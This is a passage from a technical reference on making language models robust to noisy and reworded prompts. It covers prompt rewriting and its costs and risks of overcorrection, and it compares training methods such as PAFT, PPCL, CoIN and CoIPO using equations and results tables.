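The noise in these experiments is artificial, but Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, used about 4,900 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. They selected conversations in which the user showed dissatisfaction with an answer, then gave a language model the prompt behind that answer and the conversation so far. The model first classified the prompt as needing no change, some change or heavy change. If the prompt needed a change, the model rewrote it and listed any assumptions it had made. A chatbot answered the new version, and GPT-4o judged whether the new answer was better than the one in the log.

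| Rewriter | Chatbot | New answer better (%) | New answer worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 3B | 42.6 | 56.7 |
| Ministral 3B | GPT-4o | 66.8 | 31.8 |

The results suggest that rewriting helps, but they can't show how much. With the same rewriter, replacing the small chatbots with GPT-4o raised the win rate by 22 to 24 points, so the strength of the chatbot matters a lot. A fair comparison would have the same chatbot answer both the original prompt and the rewritten one. Every prompt in the sample had also already led to a disappointing answer. Where that happened by chance, running the same prompt again would often produce a better answer. GPT-4o also judged its own answers in three of the five rows.

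Besides fixing the prompts, the rewriter filled in information that many of them lacked. One rewrite added the assumption that the user had Excel 2016, and another that the user wanted the results in a particular Python data format. The new answers won somewhat more often when the conversation had five turns or more (for GPT-4o, 83% compared with 78%), probably because the rewriter had less to guess.

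### Tokens, money and delay

Each rewrite costs tokens. If the rewriter reads r tokens and writes w, and the prices per token are p_in and p_out, then:

cost of a rewrite = r × p_in + w × p_out

Mu and colleagues recorded how many tokens RoP used on 254 misspelt AQUA problems. These are the averages per question:

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the noisy question with a plain prompt | 138 | 490 |
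| Correcting the question | 163 | 85 |
| Answering the corrected question | 106 | 442 |

Correcting 1,000 questions before the model answers them raises the total cost from $5.18 to $5.80, or by 12%, at prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. These prices are invented round figures, because list prices vary widely between models. The correction costs about $1.17, but answering then costs $4.63 instead of $5.18 because the corrected questions and their answers are a little shorter.

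The paper reports a much higher figure, 1,493 tokens per question compared with 628 for the plain prompt. Almost half of those tokens were used to write the two instructions, which happens only once, and the paper averages them over just 254 questions. Over a million questions, they would add almost nothing to the average, and RoP would use about 795 tokens per question, 27% more than the plain prompt. By the same calculation, it would use 93% more with homophones and 5% less with irrelevant sentences. PGO's search also runs only once. It used between about 26,000 and 1.04 million tokens, depending on the task, and afterwards each request uses extra tokens only if the new instruction is longer than the old one.

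Correction seems to add little computation here because the answers are long. The grammar task needs only a one-word answer, so a corrector that returns the full prompt would use more computation than answering does, because it has to write out the instruction and the sentence again even if only one letter was wrong.

Rewriting also adds a delay, because the answering model can't start until the new prompt is complete. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so users mostly notice the wait before the first word. If the rewriter produces 100 tokens per second, for example, a corrected prompt of 85 tokens adds 0.85 seconds, plus the time to read the original and send it to another server. Rewriting a 1,000-token message would add about 10 seconds. A smaller rewriter would be faster and cheaper, and Sarkar and colleagues' results with Ministral 3B suggest that it might be good enough.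 The rewriter could also save time by returning only its changes, and a spelling checker would add hardly any delay.

Yang and colleagues favor training the model instead because rewriting adds cost and delay each time the model is used, while training happens beforehand. They also argue that rewriting errors carry over into the answer and can move it away from what the user wanted.

### When rewriting does more harm than good

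Whether such errors matter depends on how often they occur, and that is measurable. Let q be the share of prompts that are noisy, s the repair rate (the share of noisy prompts that the rewriter restores) and h the rate of harm (the share of clean prompts that it damages). The average change in accuracy is then:

net gain = q × s × (A_clean − A_noisy) − (1 − q) × h × (A_clean − A_damaged)

As an illustration, suppose a fifth of all prompts are noisy and the rewriter restores 80% of the noisy ones. Suppose also that accuracy is 84% on clean prompts, 76% on noisy prompts and 40% on clean prompts that the rewriter has damaged.

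| Harm rate h | Gain on noisy prompts | Loss on clean prompts | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.28 points | 0.70 points | +0.58 points |
| 0.04 | 1.28 points | 1.41 points | −0.13 points |

The rewriter improves overall accuracy only if its harm rate is below about 3.6%. This limit is low because most prompts are clean and because a harmful rewrite lowers accuracy far more than noise does. A wrong correction can change what the prompt asks for, while a typo usually leaves the request readable.

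The break-even harm rate is even lower for models that tolerate noise well. Claude Opus 4.5 lost between two and three points in Romanou and colleagues' test of chain of thought. If a model loses only two points on noisy prompts and everything else stays the same, the break-even rate falls to 0.9%. If the loss is still eight points but half of the prompts are noisy, it rises to about 15%. Rewriting therefore makes the most sense when the model handles noise poorly and many of its prompts are noisy.

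The results for RoP's correction step give a rough idea of s. The step recovered between 16% and 85% of the lost accuracy, so assuming 80% is optimistic. The effective repair rate can be negative, as on SingleEq, where noise had lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and the spelling checker lowered it by another 2.8.

Much less is known about h. Mu and colleagues tested RoP only on noisy questions, and a method can do well on such a test while damaging many clean prompts. To measure h, the same model must answer clean prompts with and without rewriting. With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of about 3%, the margin of error would be around one percentage point, just about enough to tell 2% from 4%. Models that sample their answers would also need repeated runs.

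### Overcorrection and changed intent

The best evidence on needless changes comes from research on grammar correction, where overcorrection means changing text that was already correct, such as by replacing a word with a synonym or polishing the style. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) also counts as overcorrection irrelevant additions such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence:", which would become a stray sentence in a prompt.

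Karpo and Chernodub measured precision and recall on essays by learners of English. Precision is the share of a model's edits that match those of a human corrector, and recall is the share of the human corrector's edits that the model also makes. They combined the two in a score called F0.5:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

This formula gives precision more weight. According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), researchers in this field consider a wrong change worse than a missed error. Precision also matters more in rewriting prompts when damaging the prompt does more harm than leaving the noise in.

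These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026:

| Prompt for the corrector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all grammar and spelling errors | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| Make minimal edits and don't paraphrase | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Minimal edits, with eight examples and a list of error types | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 |

With the simplest prompt, about 42% of the model's edits did not match the human corrector's, so recent models still overcorrect. The strict prompt reduced that share to 30%, but it also made the model miss many more errors.

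These percentages are shares of edits, not of prompts, and some edits that differ from the human corrector's are acceptable. Most synonyms and commas in a prompt also make no difference to the answer. The harm rate, which includes only changes that spoil the answer, could therefore be far below 42%.

Some corrections make the answer wrong because they change text that the question depends on. In the grammar task, a corrector that receives the whole prompt may also correct the sentence to be judged. If this makes an unacceptable sentence acceptable, the model gives the wrong answer to the original question. Similar problems arise when a user asks whether "definately" is the right spelling, quotes a document word for word, or asks why a program with a misspelt variable name fails. None of these studies counts how often rewriters change names, code or quotations.

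Sarkar and colleagues measured how often rewriting changed the user's intent. Human judges, who were also authors on the paper, compared 100 rewritten prompts with the originals. They judged that 74% clearly kept the user's intent, 21% kept it somewhat and 5% did worse. With only 100 prompts, the true share of the worst group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The original prompts had also led to poor answers, so there was more reason to change them than there would be with clean prompts.

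Most of the rewrites that lost the intent came from writing tasks. When a prompt asked for explicit or inappropriate content, the rewriter often turned it into a harmless request for something else. For programming prompts, rewrites that added detail or spelled out the goal were more likely to change the intent than rewrites that only tidied the structure. The rewriter also sometimes followed the prompt instead of rewriting it. For example, when a prompt began with "modify:", the rewriter modified the text that followed.

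### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to leave clean prompts alone. Sarkar and colleagues' rewriter had the option of labelling a prompt "NO MOD", and a separate check could also pick out clean prompts before any rewriting starts. Suppose that, in the illustrative example with a harm rate of 4%, such a check sends 80% of the noisy prompts and only 10% of the clean ones to the rewriter. The gain falls from 1.28 to 1.02 points, but the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.14, so the net change goes from −0.13 to +0.88 points. This assumes that clean prompts mistaken for noisy ones are no easier to damage than other clean prompts. In practice, they may well be the ones with code and unusual names, which a rewriter is most likely to spoil.

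An application can also withhold parts of the prompt from the rewriter. Its template marks where the data begins, so it can protect a quoted document or a sentence the model has to judge. Code blocks and text in quotation marks are also easy to recognise. Names are harder to recognise unless the application has a list of them, such as a list of its tools.

For the remaining text, the rewriter's instructions matter. Karpo and Chernodub's strict prompts reduced needless edits, but asking for balance doesn't always work. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) gave a language model an overcorrected and an undercorrected version of each sentence and told it to avoid both faults, and overall performance dropped.

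*Edit-level Majority Voting* describes a more cautious method, in which one model corrects the same text several times and the method keeps only the edits that enough versions share. A higher threshold leaves only the edits the model makes consistently. Writing eight versions takes about eight times as many tokens as writing a single correction.

Karpo and Chernodub also found that models make fewer changes when they correct many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 together. Overcorrection is therefore most likely when a model corrects a single chat message. Karpo and Chernodub suggest adding other faulty sentences to the message and discarding the corrections to those sentences, but they haven't tested this, and it would use more tokens.

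When a person is waiting for the answer, the application can show the edit and offer to undo it, as search engines do with misspelt queries. Only the user knows what the prompt was supposed to say. But showing the edit works only if users read it, and it doesn't help when one program sends prompts to another.

Asking the user a question suits prompts with missing information better than prompts with typos. If a prompt doesn't say which version of Excel the user has, correcting its wording won't supply that information. Sarkar and colleagues recommend that the model ask a follow-up question early in a conversation, when it has little context to guess from. Asking takes an extra turn, so it makes little sense for a typo like "decmde", which has only one plausible reading.

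## Training a model on many wordings of the same task

Developers can train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a request, instead of repairing each prompt. The simplest way is to put more wordings into the training data. Consistency training and contrastive training also penalize the model when equivalent prompts produce different probabilities or hidden states.

### Fine-tuning on several wordings

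In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives prompts with their correct answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For an instruction I, data x and a correct answer y of l tokens:

L_CE = −(1/l) Σ_k log p(y_k | I, x, y_<k)

Here y_<k stands for the answer tokens before token k. If the answer is a single token, the loss is 0.48 when that token has a probability of 0.62 and 0.11 when its probability is 0.90.

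SFT often uses one fixed template per dataset, so the model can come to depend on that template. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 450 prompts per task on Llama 3 8B, before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy, but typically fewer than 10% of the prompts came close to the best result. In one example, two prompts that differed by one word scored 86% and 67%.

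Their remedy, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT), works as follows:

1. Ten language models write about 450 prompts for the task, some with human-written examples to imitate and some without.
2. A random split sets 50 of the prompts aside for testing and leaves 400 for training.
3. Training picks one of the 400 at random, uses it for a few steps (four by default), and then picks another.

Each example appears once per pass over the data, with whichever prompt is current, so PAFT needs no more training steps than ordinary SFT. The table shows accuracy with the 50 unseen prompts, averaged over five test sets of common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The spread is the standard deviation across prompts.

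| Prompts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| One hand-written prompt | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| One prompt from the robust search PGO | 81.6 | 3.5 |
| One prompt from another search method, ZOPO | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| PAFT with default settings | 87.5 | 1.3 |

(The paper's main results use a different number of steps per prompt for each test set, apparently whichever gave the best score. The default setting does almost as well, so this selection hardly matters.)

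PAFT therefore raised accuracy and cut the spread by more than half compared with the best single prompt. About ten good prompts were often enough, and adding more helped little. The models trained with PAFT also took about a quarter as long to finish the tests as the other fine-tuned models, which Wei and colleagues attribute to shorter outputs. If the other models sometimes wrote more than the task required, part of their lower accuracy may have been due to the format of their answers.

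However, the test was fairly easy, because the unseen prompts came from the same ten language models as the training prompts, and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task. Their results show that a model can learn to handle new wordings of a task it was trained on, but not how well it handles typos or new tasks.

### Measuring how far two sets of probabilities differ

Consistency training needs a number for how much the model's output changes between two prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the same tokens:

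KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. In the invented example at the start of this reference, a flaw in the prompt changed the probabilities of two tokens from 62% and 38% to 48% and 52%. Its value there is 0.62 × log(0.62/0.48) + 0.38 × log(0.38/0.52), or about 0.039.

KL has two awkward properties. Swapping p and q changes the result, and the divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that p considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each set with their average, m:

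JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½ (p + q)

JS ranges from 0 to log 2 (about 0.69). In the example it is only 0.01, even though the most probable token has changed. If the probabilities had gone from 95% and 5% to 5% and 95%, it would have been 0.49. A penalty on JS therefore acts mainly on large shifts in probability, and it is very small when the most probable token changes but the two probabilities stay close.

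### Consistency training with PPCL

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) introduced a method known as PPCL. It trains on a clean and a perturbed version of each prompt, with this loss:

L = λ₁ L_CE(clean) + λ₂ L_CE(perturbed) + λ₃ JS(p̄_clean, p̄_perturbed)

The first two terms, the cross-entropy terms, reward the correct answer to each version, and the last penalises any difference between the two outputs. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts. Without the cross-entropy terms, a model could minimise the loss by giving the same useless answer to every prompt.

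p̄ is the model's next-token probabilities averaged over all the tokens of the answer. For a one-word label, averaging changes nothing. In a longer answer, it discards the order of the tokens, so differences at separate positions can partly cancel out. The model also receives the correct earlier tokens at each step during training, so the penalty can't measure how an early difference grows when the model writes the answer itself.

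The researchers tested PPCL only on small datasets of requests to voice assistants and similar systems, where the model had to identify what the user wanted and pick out details such as a place. They expected the method to work on other tasks but had not shown that it did.

PPCL needs a correct answer for every training prompt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. It is one of several methods that, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, use the model's own predictions for some wordings as labels for others. These methods can use unlabelled prompts, which are much easier to collect, but they risk training the model to give the same wrong answer across wordings.

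### Contrastive training with CoIN

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compare hidden states instead of output probabilities. Their method, CoIN, looks at three kinds of input, each consisting of an instruction, its data and the correct answer:

- The anchor is an ordinary training example.
- The positive has the same data and answer as the anchor but a reworded instruction.
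- The negatives have the anchor's instruction but different data and a different answer.

Yan and colleagues first tried negatives from other tasks, but these helped little because the model's hidden states already kept different tasks apart.

CoIN takes the hidden state of the last token of each input. If h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the states of the anchor, the positive and the negatives, and sim is the cosine similarity, the contrastive loss is:

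L_ctr = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ_j exp(sim(h, h⁻_j)/τ)) ]

The loss falls as the positive moves closer to the anchor and the negatives move away. The temperature τ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. With a similarity of 0.90 to the positive and 0.80 to a single negative, the loss is 0.13. If both similarities were 0.90, the loss would be 0.69.

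The full loss adds this term to the cross-entropy:

L = L_CE + min(λ, L_CE / L_ctr) × L_ctr

The ratio scales the contrastive term to the size of the cross-entropy, and λ (here 1,000) limits the scaling. The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but it describes λ as an upper bound, which is true only with "min".

Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on 25 datasets. For comparison, they trained another version on the same data with only the cross-entropy loss. They then tested both versions on ten datasets of familiar tasks with unseen instructions.

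| Instructions | Cross-entropy only (%) | CoIN (%) | Accuracy drop, cross-entropy only | Accuracy drop, CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2 | 71.1 | | |
| Misspelt (DeepWordBug) | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Words replaced (TextFooler) | 63.1 | 67.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Random strings added (CheckList) | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Reworded | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

CoIN gained 2.9 points on average by these figures (the paper's abstract says 2.5). Unlike PGO's optimised instructions, it also reduced the accuracy drop for three of the four kinds of noise. The only variation in the training data was reworded instructions, with no typos, so the benefit carried over to noise that the model had not been trained on. The gain was smallest for rewordings.

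The gains also varied by task, from 6.3 points for judging grammar and 5.4 for recognising paraphrases to less than 2 for sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Yan and colleagues chose λ using results on this same benchmark, which probably makes CoIN look slightly better than it is.

### A comparison under equal conditions

These papers used different models, data and tests, so their results can't show which method is best. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared the methods side by side on four base models: Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, it used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

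The training data came from 48 datasets for tasks including question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis. The 11 test datasets covered tasks absent from training, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. People had written several templates for each dataset. For a question about why someone couldn't see a cinema screen, one template begins "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative", while in another the user is "hesitating between two options".

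Sadrieh and Štefánik also asked whether it matters how training mixes the templates. Training processes examples in batches, and they built the batches in four ways:

| Strategy | Contents of a batch |
|---|---|
| Single | Examples in the only template that the dataset has in training |
| All shuffled | A random mixture of examples and templates |
| All in one batch | A few examples, each in every template |
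| One at a time | Many examples, all in the same template |

"Single" is ordinary SFT, and "one at a time" resembles PAFT. PPCL and CoIN add their extra terms to training on several templates.

The main score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. Each cell below gives the average over all test templates, followed by the score with the worst template of each dataset.

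| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
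| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Training on several templates helped the two small models. With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B.

Some of this gain came from longer training, because a dataset with six templates supplies six versions of each example. To check how much, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models on a single template for five passes instead of one. The worst-template scores rose to only 0.242 and 0.354, so extra training accounts for about a fifth of the gain in the Llama model and a third in the Qwen model.

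The larger models benefited less. On Llama3.1-8B, every method that trained on several templates, except CoIN, lowered the worst-template score. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that ordinary SFT had left this model little room to improve.

The results also give little support to PPCL and CoIN. Simple batching matched or beat both in most cases, without an extra loss term or specially constructed batches. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, but it led shuffled batches by only half a point. It also had the highest worst-template score on Llama3.1-8B, about one point above ordinary SFT.

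PPCL did better under log-likelihood scoring, which ranks the listed options without requiring a written answer. On Llama3.1-8B, PPCL reached 58.7% on average and 48.7% with the worst template, while the next-best scores were 56.5% and 45.8%. On Qwen3-8B, all the methods scored within 0.3 points of each other.

The differences between templates were also much smaller on this measure. For Qwen3-8B after ordinary SFT, the gap between the best and worst templates was 7 points, compared with 34 on ROUGE-L. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer ROUGE-L because users receive written answers, and a ranking of fixed options can hide large changes in what the model writes. Comparing the two measures suggests that much of the ROUGE-L gap reflects changes in what the model writes rather than in which of the listed options it ranks highest.

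### What the remaining gap consists of

Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst scores is still 40% to 57% of the average score after training with any of the methods. The upper end seems to come from ordinary SFT, since the averages of the scores above give it a gap of 56%. Training with several templates narrows the gap noticeably, to between 40% and 47%, but most of it remains.

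Some of this gap comes from the reply format rather than the wording of the task. Some templates for the same dataset require different replies, such as "yes" in one and the text of an option in another. ROUGE-L can give partial credit to a wrong reply that shares words with the right one, which is more likely with long options than with "yes" and "no". Two templates may therefore score differently even if the model makes the same choice.

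*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the master's thesis that Sadrieh submitted in July 2026, has figures that separate the two cases. These are the gaps for shuffled batches, calculated as shares of the average score:

| Model | All test templates | Only templates with the same expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% | 17% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 60% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 20% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 33% | 10% |

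The gap is less than half as large among templates with the same expected answers. There are fewer of these templates, which by itself would reduce the gap somewhat. Still, a gap of 40% to 57% probably overstates how much rewording alone changes these models' answers.

Whether the model has been trained on the task also matters. The thesis tested the models on new examples from the 48 training datasets, with templates used in training. After training with shuffled batches, the gap was 8% to 10% of the average score for three of the four models and 29% for Qwen3-8B. This agrees with PAFT's good results on familiar tasks. Someone who trains a model for one known task can therefore expect more from varied prompts than someone who wants it to handle any request.

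### Conflicting updates within a batch

To explain these results, Sadrieh and Štefánik first examined the gradients, which specify how training should change each parameter to reduce the loss. When a batch contains every template of an example, training averages their gradients.

In the two Llama models, the gradients from different templates had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. But for 57% of the parameters in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, at least two templates gave gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth. The templates conflicted most in the early layers, which fits the evidence that these layers process the surface form of the text.

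Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that templates interfere with each other when they share a batch, and that using one template per batch avoids the problem. But their measure makes the conflict look larger than it is, because it counts a parameter if any two templates disagree on its sign. The datasets have about six templates on average, and if the signs were random, six templates would disagree on 97% of the parameters.

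The scores don't show much harm from interference either. Putting all templates in one batch gave a higher worst-template score than using one template per batch in three of the four models. But it lowered the best-template score by two to three points on the two small models, which is why Sadrieh and Štefánik rate it lower. The average scores differed by at most one point and were higher with mixed batches on both 8B models. Using one template per batch also doesn't remove the conflict, because successive updates can still push a parameter in opposite directions.

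### Why the extra loss terms added so little

CoIN and PPCL may have failed because training never achieved what their extra terms reward. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested this by measuring those quantities directly.

One test measured how much more similar hidden states were for the same example in different templates than for different examples. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with any other method. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and it did worse than the best simple batching on the Llama models.

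CoIN therefore learned to separate inputs when the correct answer was attached, but hardly at all from the prompt alone, which is all a user gives it. This is likely because the negatives always have a different answer from the anchor, so the model can tell them apart by the answer and ignore the prompt.

In the thesis, moving the loss to the last token of the prompt raised the difference at that token to 0.61 in the two small models, from 0.21 in the Llama model and 0.08 in the Qwen model. But the average ROUGE-L score fell by 0.4 points in the Llama model and 4.4 points in the Qwen model. The position of the loss therefore can't be the whole explanation, and bringing the hidden states of equivalent prompts together doesn't seem to be enough to stabilise the answers.

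PPCL's problem was different. On Llama3.2-1B, the JS divergence between templates at the start of the answer was as follows:

| Method | Training tasks, new examples | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| One at a time | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

PPCL produced the most consistent outputs on the training tasks but the least consistent on unseen ones. Training on several templates had already removed most of the divergence on the training tasks, so the penalty could reduce it only a little further.

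JS divergence was also a poor guide to performance on unseen tasks, where ordinary SFT had both the lowest divergence and the lowest average score. The thesis found that, across methods, lower divergence went with more stable answers on the training tasks, but this relation nearly disappeared on the unseen ones.

### A second set of results

The thesis compares the same methods on the same four models, but it trains only on templates that share the same expected answers. Its ranking differs from the later paper's, with shuffled batches having the highest average on every model except Llama3.2-1B, where one template per batch was best. Putting all templates in one batch gave a worst-template score of 0.289 on Llama3.2-1B, compared with 0.379 in the later paper.

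PPCL and CoIN allow a closer check, because both texts trained them on this restricted set of templates with the same learning rates and weights. These are the worst-template scores:

| Method and model | Thesis | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| PPCL, Llama3.2-1B | 0.371 | 0.316 |
| PPCL, Llama3.1-8B | 0.563 | 0.470 |
| CoIN, Llama3.2-1B | 0.384 | 0.302 |
| CoIN, Llama3.1-8B | 0.502 | 0.530 |

The scores changed by 3 to 9 points between the two texts. Slightly different filtering of the test templates may explain part of the change, but the changes are as large as many of the differences between methods, so the order of the multi-template methods is uncertain. The significance tests don't remove this uncertainty, because they resample the test questions and not the training runs. The advantage of several templates over one on the small models is fairly secure, because it appears in both texts and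 is much larger on average.

The thesis also found that average and worst-template scores generally rose with the number of training templates, up to about six per dataset, but each further template helped less. On Llama3.2-1B, two templates did better than three, probably because the third was poor. Picking a single template, even with knowledge of the templates' scores, worked less well than training on all of them, and the best template for one model was often not the best for another.

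### Merging the gradients differently

If conflicting gradients are the problem, training could combine them in a better way than averaging. The thesis proposes a method called Prompt-TIES, which adapts a technique for merging separately trained models. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each template and sets the smallest 20% of the values to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the gradients and keeps the sign of the total.
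3. It averages only the gradients that have this sign.

A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes values at random instead of the smallest ones.

The thesis evaluates these methods by how much each example's score varies across templates. It excludes examples that the model fails in every template. Comparing template averages would miss an average of 54% of the difference between an example's scores on its best and worst templates.

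On the two small models, this variance was 0.067 and 0.056 with Prompt-TIES, compared with 0.114 and 0.124 with shuffled batches. The average score also fell, by 2.2 points on the Llama model and 0.7 on the Qwen model. On the 8B models the advantage disappeared, which the thesis attributes to LoRA.

It isn't clear why the variance fell so much. On Llama3.2-1B, the output probabilities differed between templates almost exactly as much as with shuffled batches. Lower variance doesn't always mean better answers. Of six difficult examples inspected by hand in the thesis, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template in four, but one of those four answers was wrong.

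### Limits of the comparison

All the models in the comparison have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tasks have short answers from a fixed list. Larger models might benefit more from the extra loss terms, and long answers might be sensitive to wording in a different way. The comparison also includes only one version each of consistency training (PPCL) and contrastive training (CoIN).

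The settings may have put CoIN at a disadvantage. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for each method, and tuned PPCL's weight on the two small models only. They took CoIN's temperature and weight from Yan and colleagues, who had chosen them for a different model. Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, since both methods changed the quantities they penalise.

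For small imperfections, the comparison's most important limit is that it tested rewordings and changes of structure, not typos. Yan and colleagues had found that CoIN helped least with reworded instructions and more with misspellings, replaced words and random strings. The comparison therefore tested CoIN where it had helped least, and on unseen tasks. The results are a good reason to try varied templates before a more complicated loss, but they don't show whether contrastive training helps with noisy prompts. CoIPO addresses such prompts by training on pairs of clean and noisy versions.

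## CoIPO: contrastive training on pairs of clean and noisy prompts

CoIPO trains a model to give nearly the same output probabilities for a noisy prompt as for its clean version. The name stands for Contrastive Learning-based Inverse Direct Preference Optimization, and Yang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In their tests, it gave higher average accuracy than ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or CoIN. But CoIPO already had most of that lead on clean prompts, and in three of the four models, accuracy dropped less between clean and noisy prompts after plain SFT on noisy examples than after CoIPO.

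### The training data

The training prompts come from FLAN, which, according to Yan and colleagues, turns 62 public text datasets into instructions using ten hand-written templates for each. Yang and colleagues pair each clean prompt with a noisy version made by one of four procedures, chosen at random: DeepWordBug (misspellings), TextFooler (replaced words), CheckList (random strings) or StressTest (irrelevant phrases). Each entry contains both prompts, the correct answer and the name of the task. In the earlier example about hair, the noisy prompt adds only the phrase "and 1+1=2", and the correct answer to both prompts is "no".

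CoIN's training pairs deliberately contained only rewordings. Yan and colleagues argued that nobody can predict what noise prompts will contain in use, so a training method should carry over to kinds of noise it hasn't seen. Yang and colleagues instead trained on the same four kinds of noise that they later tested. Their other settings closely follow CoIN's, with the same learning rate, batch size and limit of 256 tokens per example. They trained with LoRA for one pass through the data.

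### Preference optimisation with the roles reversed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. The documentation of Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, describes it as fine-tuning on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without reinforcement learning or a separate model to score them. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is:

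L_DPO = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight the preferences get. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket is 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

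CoIPO has the word "inverse" in its name because it compares two prompts for one answer, whereas DPO compares two answers to one prompt. The output for the noisy prompt should be close to the output for its clean version and far from the output for a clean prompt from another task.

The idea of preferences between inputs predates CoIPO. *IOPO* (2024) trains models on pairs of instructions as well as pairs of responses, to help them follow complicated instructions. It reports improvements over DPO of 2.18% on data like its training data and 2.83% on other data. Unlike CoIPO, it keeps the ordinary preferences between answers and wasn't designed for noisy prompts.

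### Computing the loss

For each noisy prompt, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the clean version of the prompt and a clean prompt from a different task.
2. Append the answer to all three prompts and run the model on each. Every run produces a table of logits with one row per token.
3. Keep only the rows in which the model predicts the tokens of the answer.
4. Turn these rows into probabilities with softmax.
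5. Compare the probabilities using the KL divergence.

The third step is needed because a typo usually changes the number of tokens in a prompt, so the rows for the clean and noisy prompts don't line up. The rows for the answer still line up because the answer is the same for both prompts.

The loss is then:

L = KL(p_noisy ‖ p_clean) − KL(p_noisy ‖ p_other)

The first term shrinks as the model's output for the noisy prompt gets closer to its output for the clean version. The second lowers the loss as the output for the noisy prompt moves away from the output for the unrelated prompt.

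This example uses invented numbers and only two possible labels. The model assigns them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for the clean prompt, and 0.50 and 0.50 for the prompt from the other task. The table shows the loss for four possible outputs for the noisy prompt.

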